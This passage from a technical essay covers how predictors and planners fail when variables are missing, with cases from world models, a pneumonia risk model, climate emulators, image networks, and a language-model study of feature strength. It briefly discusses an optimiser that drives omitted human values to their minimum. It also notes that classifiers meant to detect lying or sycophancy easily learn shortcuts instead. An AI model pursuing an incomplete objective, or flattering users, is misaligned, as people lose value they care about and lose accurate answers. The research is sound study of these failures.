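| 6 | 4 | 36 | 24 |
| 7 | 3 | 49 | 21 |
| 8 | 2 | 64 | 16 |
| 9 | 1 | 81 | 9 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

The planner chooses a = 10 and b = 0. It forecasts 100 and gets 0, when 25 was possible. Choosing a whole-number division at random would have given 15 on average, so using this forecast is worse than using none. A small step away from equal shares lowers the value by only 1, but the forecast keeps rising with each further step, so a more thorough search ends at a worse division.

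The forecast would not become less confident as the planner approached its choice. If past projects included one with 10 units of each resource, a representation that contains only *a* is identical for that project and the planner's choice, so the choice's distance from the training data is zero.

The rules a², b² and ab fit the past projects equally well. The harm happened because training picked one of them arbitrarily, and the planner's search then made a and b unequal. If the planner had been required to buy equal amounts, the predictor would have remained perfect.

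### A theorem on omitted attributes

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) proves a general version of this result for objectives that people give to an AI system. A person cares about L attributes of the world, each of which makes the world better as it increases. Because resources are limited, the attributes can't all increase indefinitely. The system's objective depends on only some of these attributes, and it increases with each of those.

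If optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from the objective ends up at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, the system could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise one that the objective includes, so the state would not be final. In the example above, b is the omitted attribute and its minimum is 0.

Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster. In the ten-unit example, the loss stops at 25 because b can't fall below 0. A second theorem gives two conditions under which the person's loss has no limit. First, a large enough change in any direction must be either impossible or undesirable (formally, for any given value, the set of feasible states with at least that value must be compact). Second, the lowest possible value of at least one omitted attribute must be low enough. The person then ends up below any given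 level of value, whichever attributes the objective includes and whichever algorithm optimises it.

The decline can follow a period of improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe a recommendation system with four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. The total value is their sum, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100. Suppose none can fall below zero, revenue and quality start at 1, and diversity and well-being start at 7, for a total of 16. A system that maximises only revenue and quality can first bring all four to 5, which raises the total to 20. Someone who evaluated the system at that point would see only a gain in total value. If it continues, revenue and quality reach 7.07 and the other two fall to 0, for a total of 14.1.

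One of the two remedies they consider is to hold the omitted attributes fixed while the system optimises the rest, so that any gain in the objective is a real gain. This requires a way to monitor those attributes, which may have been left out because nobody could measure them.

The other remedy is to revise the objective regularly so that it covers whichever attributes currently matter most per unit of resources. With a = 8 and b = 2, an extra unit of b is worth 8 and an extra unit of a only 2, so the objective should include b. This works if the system wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to the pace of the revisions. The person also has to notice that b is low, which they could not tell from the forecast a².

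The theorem concerns an incomplete objective rather than an incomplete forecast, but a planner that maximises a forecast uses it as an objective. In both cases, the harm depends on a and b competing for resources, because otherwise lowering b would not help the planner raise a.

### Tests of planning with world models

A robot that plans with a world model can run into the same problem, because it searches for actions with good forecasts. *stable-worldmodel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026) presents a platform for testing such planners. In its main task, Push-T, a simulated agent pushes a T-shaped block to a target position.

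Maes and colleagues compared the prediction errors of successful and failed plans in 256 trials under each of four conditions, from the training data to scenes with many visual changes. Errors increased as conditions moved further from training. Within each condition, however, the errors of successful and failed plans largely overlapped, so a small error did not mean that a plan would work. This was true for both models they tested this way, LeWorldModel and another JEPA called PLDM. They conclude that unfamiliar conditions cause the failures more than the size of the error does. Missing variables may also contribute, because a JEPA's error compares representations and can't include anything the encoder has dropped, but the experiment did not test this.

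They then changed one property of the scene at a time. DINO-WM, the third model in the table, combines DINOv2's fixed representation with a learned predictor. The figures are percentages of successful plans.

| Change to the scene | LeWorldModel | PLDM | DINO-WM |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.8 | 50.8 | 20.0 |
| Colour of the agent | 12 | 8 | 18 |
| Colour of the background | 6 | 6 | 10 |
| Shape of the agent | 26 | 52 | 18 |
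| Size of the block | 20 | 18 | 16 |

The baseline is only 50.8% because these trials started from situations produced by random actions. LeWorldModel succeeded 94% of the time on situations like those in its training data. Changes of a few points in the table may be due to chance, but the drop from 50.8% to 6% is too large for that.

In the colour tests, LeWorldModel failed to ignore the background colour, which doesn't affect how the block moves. A good model would give the same plan for any background. LeWorldModel still worked on white backgrounds, as in training, and on green ones, which match the target's usual colour, but it failed on strong red, blue or purple ones. Maes and colleagues suggest that it relies on particular colour contrasts instead of the geometry of the task.

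TD-MPC2, a world model that predicts rewards, gives a result closer to the ten-unit example. After training on a fixed set of recordings, it succeeded in only 12% of Push-T trials. The states it reached quickly drifted from those in the recordings, and Maes and colleagues suspect it chose unfamiliar actions whose forecasts were wrong. The same method worked well on other tasks when it could try its actions during training and learn from the results.

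### The pneumonia model

A medical project in the 1990s had already shown that acting on an accurate prediction can be dangerous. It aimed to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit them and treat the others at home. Rich Caruana, who worked on the project, described it with colleagues in 2015. One of the models learned that patients with asthma had a lower risk of dying.

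The pattern in the data was real. Doctors knew that asthma made pneumonia more dangerous, so they usually sent patients who had both straight to intensive care, and the treatment reduced their death rate below that of other patients. The model's inputs described patients on arrival and did not include their later treatment.

Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of patients without asthma die under ordinary care. Among patients with asthma, 20% would die under ordinary care, but all of them go to intensive care, where only 5% die. An accurate model predicts a 5% risk for a patient with asthma and 10% for one without. If the hospital sends home patients with a predicted risk below 8%, the patients with asthma lose the intensive care that kept their risk at 5%, and their death rate rises to at least 20%.

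The model's confidence does not drop when a patient will be treated differently, because the patient's details on arrival are the same whichever treatment follows. Recording the treatment would not be enough if every patient with asthma went to intensive care, because the data would contain no example of what happens to one who did not.

The project's most accurate model was a neural network, but the team decided not to use it on patients. They had found the asthma pattern in a different model, whose rules people could read. They could have corrected that one pattern in the network, but it might have learned others that nobody had noticed.

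### Misspecified models

Statisticians call a model misspecified if none of its possible settings reproduces the true relationship. With more data, the fitted model approaches the best available approximation, which depends on where the data came from. If the truth is y = x² and the model is a straight line, the best slope is 1 for data spread evenly between 0 and 1, and 5 for data spread evenly between 2 and 3. Even unlimited data from one range would not produce a line that fits both.

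A missing variable can cause the same problem without any visible misfit. The rule a² fits every past project exactly, so it is well specified for those data, but it is misspecified for a range that includes unequal amounts of a and b. No measure of fit on past projects can show this.

The fitted model may also predict the recorded outcome accurately but be wrong about the quantity a decision depends on. The pneumonia model predicted deaths under the care patients received. The hospital needed to know how dangerous the illness would be without intensive care, which nobody had recorded for patients with asthma. Calling the model's output "risk" made these two quantities seem the same.

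A predictor that guides actions therefore has to be accurate both under the conditions that produced the data and under the conditions those actions would create. The latter include unequal amounts of the two resources in the planner's case, and patients with asthma going home in the hospital's case.

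## Searching the data for a missing variable

A predictor's mistakes can often reveal a variable that it has dropped completely, even though a confidence score can't. A developer who has recorded data but can't run new experiments has five main ways to look for such a variable. The easiest reuses existing predictions, and the most demanding require training new models.

### Do the errors depend on a candidate variable?

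Suppose the predictor that uses only the background classifies 500 of the cow photographs and 500 of the camel photographs. It gives "cow" a probability of 0.95 on grass and 0.05 on sand. The residual for each photograph is the true answer (1 for a cow, 0 for a camel) minus this probability.

| Animal and background | Photographs | Error rate | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | 475 | 0% | +0.05 |
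| Cow on sand | 25 | 100% | +0.95 |
| Camel on sand | 475 | 0% | −0.05 |
| Camel on grass | 25 | 100% | −0.95 |

The 50 exceptions hold all the errors. But the error rate is 5% for cows and 5% for camels, so a developer who only counted errors by shape would find nothing. The residuals do depend on shape. They average +0.095 for cows and −0.095 for camels, while their average is zero on grass and zero on sand. The predictor has therefore extracted everything the background offers, and the shape has more to add. (The developer needs a measurement of shape that doesn't come from the label, for instance from software that traces outlines, because the residuals of any imperfect predictor depend on the label itself.)

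Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, turn this idea into a formal test. To check whether X helps predict Y when Z is already known, they predict both X and Y from Z, multiply the two residuals for each example, and compare the average product with zero. With shape as X, the label as Y and the background as Z, the average product is 0.0475, or 7.7 standard errors above zero. If the background matched the label in all 1,000 photographs, every residual would be zero and the test would detect nothing.

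The test can miss a variable even when there are plenty of errors. *The Projected Covariance Measure for assumption-lean variable significance testing* (2022) points out that the test has no power when positive and negative dependence cancel. In the exclusive-or task, for example, if the predictor has the first coin flip, the label rises with the second flip in half the cases and falls with it in the other half. The average product is therefore zero, although the second flip would add a full bit of information about the label. A flexible model trained to predict the residuals from both flips would detect this dependence.

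Shah and Peters prove that if Z is continuous, a test that keeps its false-alarm rate at 5% in every case where X adds nothing beyond Z will detect any particular real effect at most 5% of the time. Useful tests therefore need an assumption, usually that the regressions on Z are accurate. A negative result rules out only the kinds of dependence the test can detect, in the conditions the data cover. A positive result can come from a poor regression. If a straight-line model misses a curved effect of temperature, humidity may predict the model's errors because humidity varies with temperature.

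The residuals should come from examples outside the training set. *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness* (2025) notes that deep networks fit their training data almost perfectly. A network that has memorised the 50 exceptions in its training set makes no errors on them.

### Does the past improve the forecast?

If a process changes over time, the developer can look for a missing variable without having a candidate in mind. The developer compares a forecast from the present state alone with one that also uses past states. If adding the past states improves the forecast, they contain relevant information that the present state lacks.

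*Learning Prognostic Variables for AI Convective Parameterizations via Symbolic Distillation* (Schönfeld, Beucler and colleagues, 2026) applied this to rainfall. Climate models divide the atmosphere into cells too large to capture individual storms, so they need a separate rule to estimate the rain in each cell. Schönfeld and colleagues averaged a month-long simulation with 2.5 km cells over 80 km cells, then trained networks to predict the rain from temperature, humidity and surface heat. A network given only the present values reached an R² of 0.52 on four days of new data. With a summary of the previous five hours, R² rose to 0.67, which is consistent with the memory term that the Mori–Zwanzig formalism predicts.

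The timing of the errors suggests that the network without memory lacked information about how far storms had developed. Over tropical land, rain in the detailed simulation peaked at about 18:30, but the network put the peak at noon, when the simulation had a dip. Sunshine starts storms, but they take hours to grow, and the patches of moist and dry air that reflect their progress are smaller than a cell. Schönfeld and colleagues then replaced the five-hour summary with four extra variables that follow simple linear equations, and still reached 0.62. Disturbances to these variables took between 50 minutes and 3 hours to fade by half, which gives a rough estimate of how long the information missing from the present values lasts.

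A positive result does not identify the missing variable. The history of one place can substitute for the present state of its neighbours. Schönfeld and colleagues checked this in a toy model of the atmosphere, where adding memory improved the long-run statistics and adding the neighbours did not, but they did not make the comparison for rainfall. The rainfall network was also not given the time of day. Memory can supply it by showing whether the temperature is rising or falling, so part of the improvement may come from that and not from the state of the storms. The benefit was also uneven, and over tropical oceans the networks with memory had a larger constant bias than the one without.

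If the past doesn't help, the missing variable may leave no trace in it, as in the altered two-state chain, or the network may have failed to use the history. *climt-paraformer* (2026) trained a network to imitate an existing rule for storms and found lower errors with a window of 5 states than with 15 or 20. A developer should try several window lengths before concluding that the past is irrelevant. *Testing for the Markov Property in Time Series* (2023) offers a formal test for data with many variables, using networks that learn to generate the data's conditional distributions.

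### Which groups have more errors?

Comparing error rates between hospitals, cameras or years can reveal a variable that nobody thought to record, if that variable differs between the groups. In the food-stamp example, a higher error rate in one state would suggest that the predictor is missing something about that state, and a developer could then discover the eligibility rules.

Comparing errors across time periods can also reveal a missing variable. In *AIMIP Phase 1*, Henn, Bretherton and colleagues (2026) compared eight AI climate models, all trained on a reconstruction of the world's weather up to 2014. The models use observed sea temperatures to simulate the atmosphere above. Most underestimated air temperatures for 2015–2024, and three (ACE2.1-ERA5, cBottle1.3 and MD-1.5) missed more of the recent warming than the others. Something that changes over decades was therefore missing from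 their predictions or had too little influence on them.

Such comparisons depend on what the records contain. Early methods for finding groups on which a predictor fails relied on recorded categories, and *BehaviorBox* (2025) explains that the category that matters may not be among them. Newer methods automatically search for groups of examples whose average loss exceeds the overall average by some margin and whose members have enough in common for a person to interpret the group.

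*CASPER* (2026) describes Domino as using representations that allow images and text to be compared directly. Domino groups examples by their content and the model's errors, then describes each group with the closest phrase from a list. For the background-only predictor, a good result would be a group described as "a cow on a beach". The grouping shouldn't rely on the predictor's own representation alone, because that may not encode the animal's shape.

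*CB-SLICE* (2026) compares its method with Domino and three others on data where the failing groups are known. One score is the true group's share of the ten examples most likely to belong to a discovered group. Another is the true group's share of the whole discovered group. Suppose the true group is 25 photographs of cows on sand. If a discovered group of 250 photographs includes all 25 and they rank at the top, the first score is 100% and the second is 10%.

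A search through many groups will also find some that did badly by chance. If every photograph has a 5% chance of an error, a group of 20 has a 1.6% chance of at least four errors, so among 100 such groups, one or two would probably have an error rate of 20% or more. The developer should therefore check any discovered group on new data. A difference that persists may still have another cause, such as fog that makes one site's photographs harder for any predictor. Equal error rates are weak evidence that no variable is missing, because the groups may all share the conditions that make the variable unnecessary, such as a background that matches the animal at every farm.

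### Where do equally accurate models disagree?

Many different models often fit the same training data equally well, which researchers call underspecification. One way to detect it is to train several models, run them on the same new inputs, which don't need labels, and look for disagreement.

Henn and colleagues tested eight models by raising every sea temperature by 2 °C or 4 °C. The models had performed similarly on many measures of past climate. Physics-based models predict that a warmer sea will warm the land more than the sea itself. Some of the AI models, including NeuralGCM and DLESyM, predicted this too. Two others predicted that the land would warm, but no more than the sea, and three predicted that it would cool. These three had also missed the most warming in 2015–2024, so the comparison between periods had already shown signs of the problem.

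Models with the same design can behave differently. *Crowdsourcing the Frontier* (2025) tested learned components that replace part of a physics-based climate model, including versions that differed only in the random numbers used at the start of training. For one design and training configuration, only one of three simulations ran to the end.

When models disagree on an input, the training data do not determine the answer for it. The disagreement doesn't show which model is right, or whether the cause is a missing variable or too little data. Agreement is harder to interpret, because the models may all have learned the same wrong variable. A network that uses shape and one that uses the background would disagree on about half of the photographs from zoos, but networks that all learned the background would agree on them. Comparing networks with different designs or training methods is therefore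 a stronger test than repeating the same training run ten times.

### Retraining on poorer input

The procedure that requires the most computation is to remove information from the input, train a new model on what remains, and compare its accuracy with the original's. Retraining matters because a model given blurred photographs, for example, may fail only because it was not trained on any.

If the developer blurs the outlines of the animals but keeps the green and yellow behind them, the background-only predictor still reaches 95% accuracy. An unchanged score could mean either that the original model wasn't using the detail or that the detail had nothing to add. To tell which, the developer needs other evidence that the detail is useful. If accuracy falls, the original model was using the detail, but perhaps as a shortcut.

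The climate model ACE2 used the concentration of carbon dioxide (CO₂) in this way. It forecasts the atmosphere six hours ahead from the atmosphere's present state, the sea temperature and the CO₂ concentration, and repeats this step to simulate decades. *ACE2* (2024) reported that a version trained without CO₂ somewhat underestimated past warming, so the original had been relying on it. But this reliance was partly wrong. Physics-based models reproduce the historical warming even with CO₂ fixed at its pre-industrial level, as long as the seas warm as observed. Clark, Arcomano and colleagues fixed CO₂ at its 1979 level in *Disentangling the effects of sea surface temperature and CO2* (2026), and ACE2 warmed by only about 0.3 °C between 1980 and 2020.

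Sea temperature and CO₂ rose together in the training data, so ACE2 could match the past while giving CO₂ too much weight. Clark and colleagues fixed this by training a new model on simulations in which the sea warmed steadily and CO₂ changed at random every 30 days. With the sea 4 °C warmer, the new model's temperature response had a root-mean-square difference of only 0.22 °C from the physics-based model's, whereas ACE2 had cooled the land. A third model, trained on more varied climates but without the random CO₂, did reasonably well with CO₂ fixed at its 1979 level but worse in harsher tests.

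ACE2.1-ERA5, one of the three models that cooled the land, had no CO₂ input and still failed to learn the warming trend from sea temperatures. The trend in sea temperature is small compared with its seasonal and yearly swings. Yermakov, Arcomano and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE*, therefore hid up to 20 of the model's 44 inputs at random during training, so that the model couldn't depend on any single one. For 2015–2024, this reduced the shortfall in warming from 0.28 to 0.18 °C per decade.

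Removing an input sometimes makes a model work better. Brenowitz and Bretherton (2019), in *Spatially Extended Tests of a Neural Network Parametrization Trained by Coarse-graining*, trained a network to predict the heating and moistening that storms cause. It worked in a single column of air with prescribed surroundings, but when they connected it to a full atmospheric model, the simulation crashed within days. The network had learned that rain coincides with conditions more than 10 km up. When they removed those inputs, the simulation was stable. A follow-up, *Interpreting and Stabilizing Machine-learning Parametrizations of Convection* (2020), explains that storms carry moisture upwards, so moisture at that height is largely a result of the rain, not its cause. Removing the same inputs did not stabilise some other networks.

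### Infrared images of prostate tissue

*Anatomy of a Failure* (Oh, Kwark and colleagues, 2026) used input with less information to explain why richer images gave worse predictions. Pathologists usually look for tumours in tissue stained with pink and purple dyes. An infrared microscope can instead measure how strongly each point in the tissue absorbs light at chosen wavelengths, which depends on the proteins, nucleic acids and lipids there. Oh and colleagues imaged 51 tissue sections from 14 patients at ten infrared wavelengths, then stained and photographed the same sections. They cut both sets of images into 9,639 matching tiles and trained a ResNet-50 image network to recognise tiles with a tumour. Their results are averages over 15 random splits of the patients into training and test groups.

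| Input | Training accuracy | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stained images | 90.1% | 83.9% |
| Infrared images | 87.6% | 76.4% |
| Infrared, averaged over the whole tile | 82.6% | 76.0% |
| Stained images synthesised from infrared | 89.5% | 83.2% |

Always answering "no tumour" would be correct for 69% of the tiles, and the infrared network is only about 7 points more accurate. The uncertainty ranges for test accuracy on stained and infrared images overlap slightly, but the ranges for AUROC do not. The average AUROC is 0.91 for stained images and 0.83 for infrared.

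The infrared images contained the missing information. Oh and colleagues trained a separate network to turn an infrared image into an imitation of the stained one, and a classifier trained on these imitations reached 83.2%. The translation network had learned from pairs of real images which patterns to bring out, but for a new tile it had only the infrared data. The infrared classifier had therefore either failed to encode the missing variable or failed to use it.

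To find out what was missing, Oh and colleagues averaged the pixels over larger and larger blocks and retrained the network each time. In the extreme case, each tile became a single average spectrum with no spatial detail. The stained-image networks lost more than 20 points of accuracy, while the infrared networks lost less than half a point. The infrared networks trained with and without spatial detail made the same prediction on 84% of tiles, including many of the same mistakes. Full detail raised training accuracy by about 5 points, so the networks had learned some spatial patterns, but these didn't help with new patients.

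Spatial detail in infrared images is probably useful for finding tumours, because the useful patterns in the synthesised stained images came from the infrared data. The unchanged accuracy alone could have meant that this detail was useless.

Oh and colleagues also weakened or distorted one cue at a time in the test images and measured how much the trained networks' outputs changed. Cue-conflict tests, by contrast, make two cues point to different answers. For the infrared networks, changes to colour (the relative strength of the ten wavelengths) accounted for 79% of the total response, shape for 20% and texture for 1%. For the stained-image networks, each of the three accounted for more than 20%. Over 70% of the infrared networks' response to spatial patterns came from the broadest ones, with fewer than 3.5 cycles across the tile, while the stained-image networks responded most to the finest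 patterns.

The likely cause is the simplicity bias described earlier. The average spectrum alone fits 82.6% of the training tiles, which leaves little pressure to learn anything harder. The number of wavelengths was probably not the problem, because compressing the ten into three lowered accuracy to between 68.5% and 74.3%. Results from networks trained on single wavelengths also support simplicity bias as the explanation. The more useful a wavelength was without spatial detail, the less the network trained on it responded to fine patterns.

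A comparison of subgroups supported the same conclusion. The infrared networks did especially badly on tiles with only a small area of tumour, where averaging over the tile would dilute the tumour's signal most. Their confidence was also a less reliable guide to their errors. The typical gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.16, compared with 0.11 for stained images, and setting aside the tiles that 11 different scores marked as most uncertain helped less than for stained images.

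Methods designed to make networks more robust recovered only part of the difference.

| Method | Test accuracy on infrared |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 76.4% |
| Varying colours or hiding patches in training | 78.4–79.7% |
| Giving more weight to difficult or unusual examples | 78.6–80.4% |
| Suppressing simple or memorised features | 78.8–80.0% |
| Other losses, ensembles and uncertainty methods | 76.5–79.6% |
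| Newer network designs | 77.3–78.9% |

Oh and colleagues suggest that many of these methods treat the easy cue as worthless, like the background in a photograph of a cow. The infrared spectrum is a genuine sign of a tumour, so suppressing it removes useful information. The best result, 84.7%, came from processing the infrared and synthesised stained images in separate networks and combining their features. That is within the uncertainty of the 83.2% for synthesised images alone. But on about 6% of tiles, the infrared networks were right and the stained-image networks were wrong, so combining them may bring further gains.

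The experts based their labels on the stained images, which may favour networks trained on those images, and the set of 14 patients is small. Oh and colleagues also cite a study of infrared prostate images in which spatial context did improve accuracy. Its labels were for individual pixels instead of whole tiles, which gives a network many more examples that the average spectrum can't explain.

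## Testing by separating variables that usually occur together

If every cow in the data stands on grass and every camel on sand, the data cannot show whether a classifier relies on the animal or the ground. The developer therefore has to find or make photographs of cows on sand or camels on grass.

### The four combinations

Two yes/no features have four possible combinations. The developer trains a classifier on two of these combinations, or takes one already trained on only those two, and tests it on the other two.

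| Photograph | In training? | Answer by shape | Answer by background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cow on grass | Yes | Cow | Cow |
| Camel on sand | Yes | Camel | Camel |
| Cow on sand | No | Cow | Camel |
| Camel on grass | No | Camel | Cow |

The two rules always disagree in the last two rows, so even twenty photographs of those kinds are informative.

The test needs both of the new combinations, because a classifier may lean towards one answer whatever the photograph contains. Suppose its log-odds for "cow" (the logarithm of the probability of "cow" divided by that of "camel") are

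b + s × shape + g × background,

where shape is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel, background is +1 for grass and −1 for sand, and b is the general leaning. The log-odds in favour of the answer by shape are then s − g + b for a cow on sand and s − g − b for a camel on grass. Their average is s − g, so the leaning cancels. With s = 1, g = 2 and b = 3, the two results are +2 and −4. A developer who tested only cows on sand would conclude that the classifier uses shape, but the average of −1 shows that the background has more influence.

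Even ten yes/no features have 1,024 combinations, so developers usually test pairs. They can use the list of changes that should make no difference, written before testing, to choose which pairs to try.

### Natural exceptions, edits and generated inputs

A developer can test a predictor on real exceptions, such as photographs of cows on beaches. A failure on these photographs can also happen in use, but whatever caused the exception may have changed other variables too. For example, if the hospitals in the pneumonia project had kept a few patients with asthma on ordinary wards, doctors would probably have chosen the mildest cases. The death rate of these patients would then understate the danger of withholding intensive care.

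Editing an existing input avoids this selection, but it can leave traces, such as the rough edges of a pasted animal. A simple control is to paste cows onto new grass as well as sand. If accuracy falls equally in both cases, the pasting is probably responsible, not the sand.

Generated inputs give the most control, but they can introduce unintended correlations. In *Do-JEPA*, Resani and Shi (2026) built a test in which a simulated robot finger either moves a block or misses it. They first collected the two kinds of case separately. A classifier given the starting positions, the action and other details of the set-up, but not the outcome, could tell the two kinds apart with an AUROC of 0.834. A model could therefore have scored well without learning how blocks move. Resani and Shi discarded the results as evidence and rebuilt the test by choosing the set-up first, running the simulation, labelling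 each case by its outcome and then balancing the distances between finger and block. The AUROC fell to 0.50, which is chance. Checking with a classifier takes little effort, but it finds leaks only in the variables that the classifier receives.

Simulators can also fail to hold everything else fixed. An early version of another test by Resani and Shi restored the objects' positions but not the simulator's record of their collisions, so two runs of the same action ended in different places.

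### Texture or shape?

A long dispute about image networks shows how much the choice of test can affect the conclusion. Many researchers had assumed that convolutional networks (CNNs), then the standard type of image network, recognise objects mainly by shape. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) first tested this with silhouettes and outlines. The networks did much worse than people, but they had trained only on photographs, so the unfamiliar style could have been the reason.

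The team then made cue-conflict images, which combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with an elephant's skin. They used style-transfer software to produce 1,280 images from 160 objects and 48 textures. Among answers that matched one of the two cues, people's matched the shape 95.9% of the time, while a ResNet-50's matched the shape 22.1% of the time and the texture 77.9%.

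The network's preference for texture does not come from its design. Geirhos and colleagues repainted the ImageNet photographs in the styles of randomly chosen paintings, so that texture no longer indicated the object. A ResNet-50 trained on these images gave answers that matched the shape 81% of the time.

Later researchers criticised both the images and the score. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, point out that the textures also contained colour and parts of outlines. The textures covered the background as well as the object, which made them easier for a network to use. People answered by clicking on icons showing each category's silhouette, which may have drawn their attention to shape.

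The score is the number of answers that match the shape, divided by the number that match either cue. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) note in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* that a network that gets the shape right 8% of the time and the texture 2% receives the same score as one with 80% and 20%. The score also depends on which answers are permitted. When CNNs could choose any ImageNet class, their answers matched the shape 4% of the time and the texture 21%, on average. When the scoring considered only preselected classes, the figures were 20% and 30%. For the same images, texture's share is therefore 84% by the first method and 60% by the second.

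### Removing one cue at a time

Burgert and colleagues weakened one cue at a time in ordinary photographs, instead of making cues conflict, and measured how much of its original accuracy each network kept. They disrupted overall shape by cutting each photograph into a 3 × 3 grid and shuffling the pieces, and disrupted local shape the same way with a 6 × 6 grid. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps most edges, and removed colour by converting the photographs to grey. The table shows the share of accuracy kept.

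| | Overall shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 96.5% | 76.3% | 97.9% | 99.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 83.2% | 27.6% | 79.5% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 94.3% | 61.8% | 86.7% | 94.8% |
| CLIP | 95.9% | 75.8% | 94.9% | 98.4% |

They concluded that CNNs depend most on local shape and are not inherently biased towards texture, and that better training can greatly reduce the dependence on local shape. When tested with the same method, networks trained on medical images depended more on colour, and networks trained on aerial and satellite images depended more on texture.

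Cue conflict shows which cue prevails when the cues disagree, while suppression shows how much accuracy on ordinary images depends on each cue. A network can follow one cue whenever the two conflict, yet classify ordinary images correctly without it. In the earlier example of gradient starvation, the background contributed 4.5 to the margin and the shape 0.5. For a cow on sand the margin is 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so the network follows the background every time in a conflict test. If the developer greys out the background instead, the margin is 0.5, and if the developer blurs away the shape, it is 4.5. The answer is right in both cases, so suppression shows no loss of accuracy from removing either cue.

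On Waterbirds, networks recognised the birds on grey backgrounds but often classified them by the background when the two conflicted. Suppressing several cues together can expose this kind of redundancy. When Burgert and colleagues suppressed two cues at once, networks did best with only shape remaining, worse with only texture, and very badly with only colour.

A comparison between cues also requires edits of similar strength. Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Shape and Texture Reliance with Category-Separability-Calibrated Suppression*, argue that shuffling may have cost more accuracy than smoothing simply because it destroyed more information about the category. They describe each image by a fixed set of measurements that involves no neural network, and calculate J, the spread between categories divided by the spread within them. The damage done by an edit is

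1 − J(edited images)/J(original images).

For example, if J falls from 4 to 3, the damage is 0.25. A blur reduced texture, and a smooth warp of the image disrupted shape. At equal damage, all five CNNs tested kept less accuracy under the blur than under the warp, which suggests that these networks depend more on texture than on shape after all.

Jiang and colleagues attribute the reversal to matching the damage, but they also replaced shuffling with warping and the edge-preserving filter with an ordinary blur. At one pair of settings that they had not matched for damage, four of the five CNNs already did worse under the blur. A ResNet-50 kept 64.1% of its accuracy under the blur and 72.3% under the warp. The choice of edits may therefore explain much of the difference. Burgert and colleagues' measurements also show that an ordinary blur removes more shape than the edge-preserving filter,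 so part of the accuracy loss that Jiang and colleagues attribute to removing texture may come from removing shape.

Kim and colleagues got a different result with 6,000 images that each contain only a shape or only a texture, from categories that people easily recognise by that cue. A network's score on each image is 1 divided by the rank it gives the right class, so ranking it second scores 1/2. By this measure a ResNet-50's preference for texture is 0.49, almost exactly neutral, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images. But because each image contains only one of the cues, the test measures how well each works alone and does not show which the network would follow if they conflicted.

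A developer who expects the usual link between two cues to break, as when cows appear on sand, needs a conflict test. Suppression is more useful when a cue may be missing or degraded, for instance when a cheaper camera blurs fine texture. In either case, the developer should describe the edit itself. "Accuracy fell to 28% after shuffling a 6 × 6 grid" is a measurement, whereas "the network relies on local shape" is an interpretation that depends on what counts as shape and what else the shuffling changed. For example, shuffling adds artificial borders between the pieces, and some networks may handle these better because their training included similar edits.

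### Which feature wins in a language model

A feature-strength study from August 2026 applied the four-combination design to text. It used 37 yes/no features, such as whether a passage is in Spanish or English, contains code, sounds formal, or makes false claims. In one comparison, a classifier learned to separate Spanish code from English prose. When tested on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

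The researchers could build 663 of the 666 possible pairs. They trained each pair in both orientations (for example, English prose against Spanish code, and English code against Spanish prose), which made 1,326 contests. One language model wrote the passages and another checked that each had the intended features. Some classifiers were made by fine-tuning all the weights of Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model. Others were probes that used the unchanged model's representation, averaged over the passage.

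The result of a contest is the average log-odds over the two new combinations, as in the cow and camel calculation. In a contest between emotional tone and lying, the fine-tuned classifier favoured the answer based on tone, with log-odds of 10.4 for an emotional, truthful passage and 5.6 (odds of about 270 to 1) for a flat passage in which every sentence was false. The result is therefore 8.0 in favour of tone.

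One number per feature, its strength, was enough to predict most of the contests:

result of A against B ≈ strength of A − strength of B.

The difference between two strengths predicts which one wins, just as the difference between two players' ratings does in chess. The researchers estimated the strengths from all pairs but one and then predicted the winner of the pair left out. They were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes.

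For probes, a short calculation explains why a single number suffices. Suppose that switching feature A on moves the average representation of a passage by a vector u, and switching B on moves it by v. Measured from the midpoint, the two training classes have means (u + v)/2 and −(u + v)/2. A simple probe scores a passage along the direction between them, u + v. A passage with A but not B has mean (u − v)/2, so its score is

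(u + v) · (u − v)/2 = (|u|² − |v|²)/2.

The cross terms cancel, and the predictor follows the feature that moves the representation further. A feature's strength is then half the squared length of its vector. This approximately matches the measurements for probes. It fits fine-tuning less well, where the model can follow a single planted word or string even though it hardly changes the average.

Features that alter the whole passage, such as its language or whether digits replace letters, were among the strongest. Lying, harmfulness and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) were among the weakest, so a classifier meant to detect them can easily learn something else. If every sycophantic reply in the training data went to a user seeking validation, the classifier may learn to recognise such users and miss sycophancy towards anyone else.

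The researchers tried several ways to help the weaker feature:

| Method | Fine-tuning | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the intended feature in the prompt | Usually moved the classifier towards it | Almost no effect |
| Making the weaker feature more extreme in the text | Moved the result by 3.7 on average | Moved the result by 0.22 on average |

An instruction before the passage barely changed how the model represented the passage, so u and v stayed nearly the same. The calculation for probes suggests that this is why naming fails.

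Adding a third combination to the training data, labelled by the intended feature, helped more. It corrected the classifier on the fourth combination for 69% of the 663 pairs, but failed consistently when the difference in strength exceeded about 12.7. Most of the failures involved behaviours such as lying. When the researchers added individual counterexamples instead, the effect depended on their number, not their share of the training data. In a large dataset, counterexamples may therefore work even if they are rare, as long as there are enough of them.

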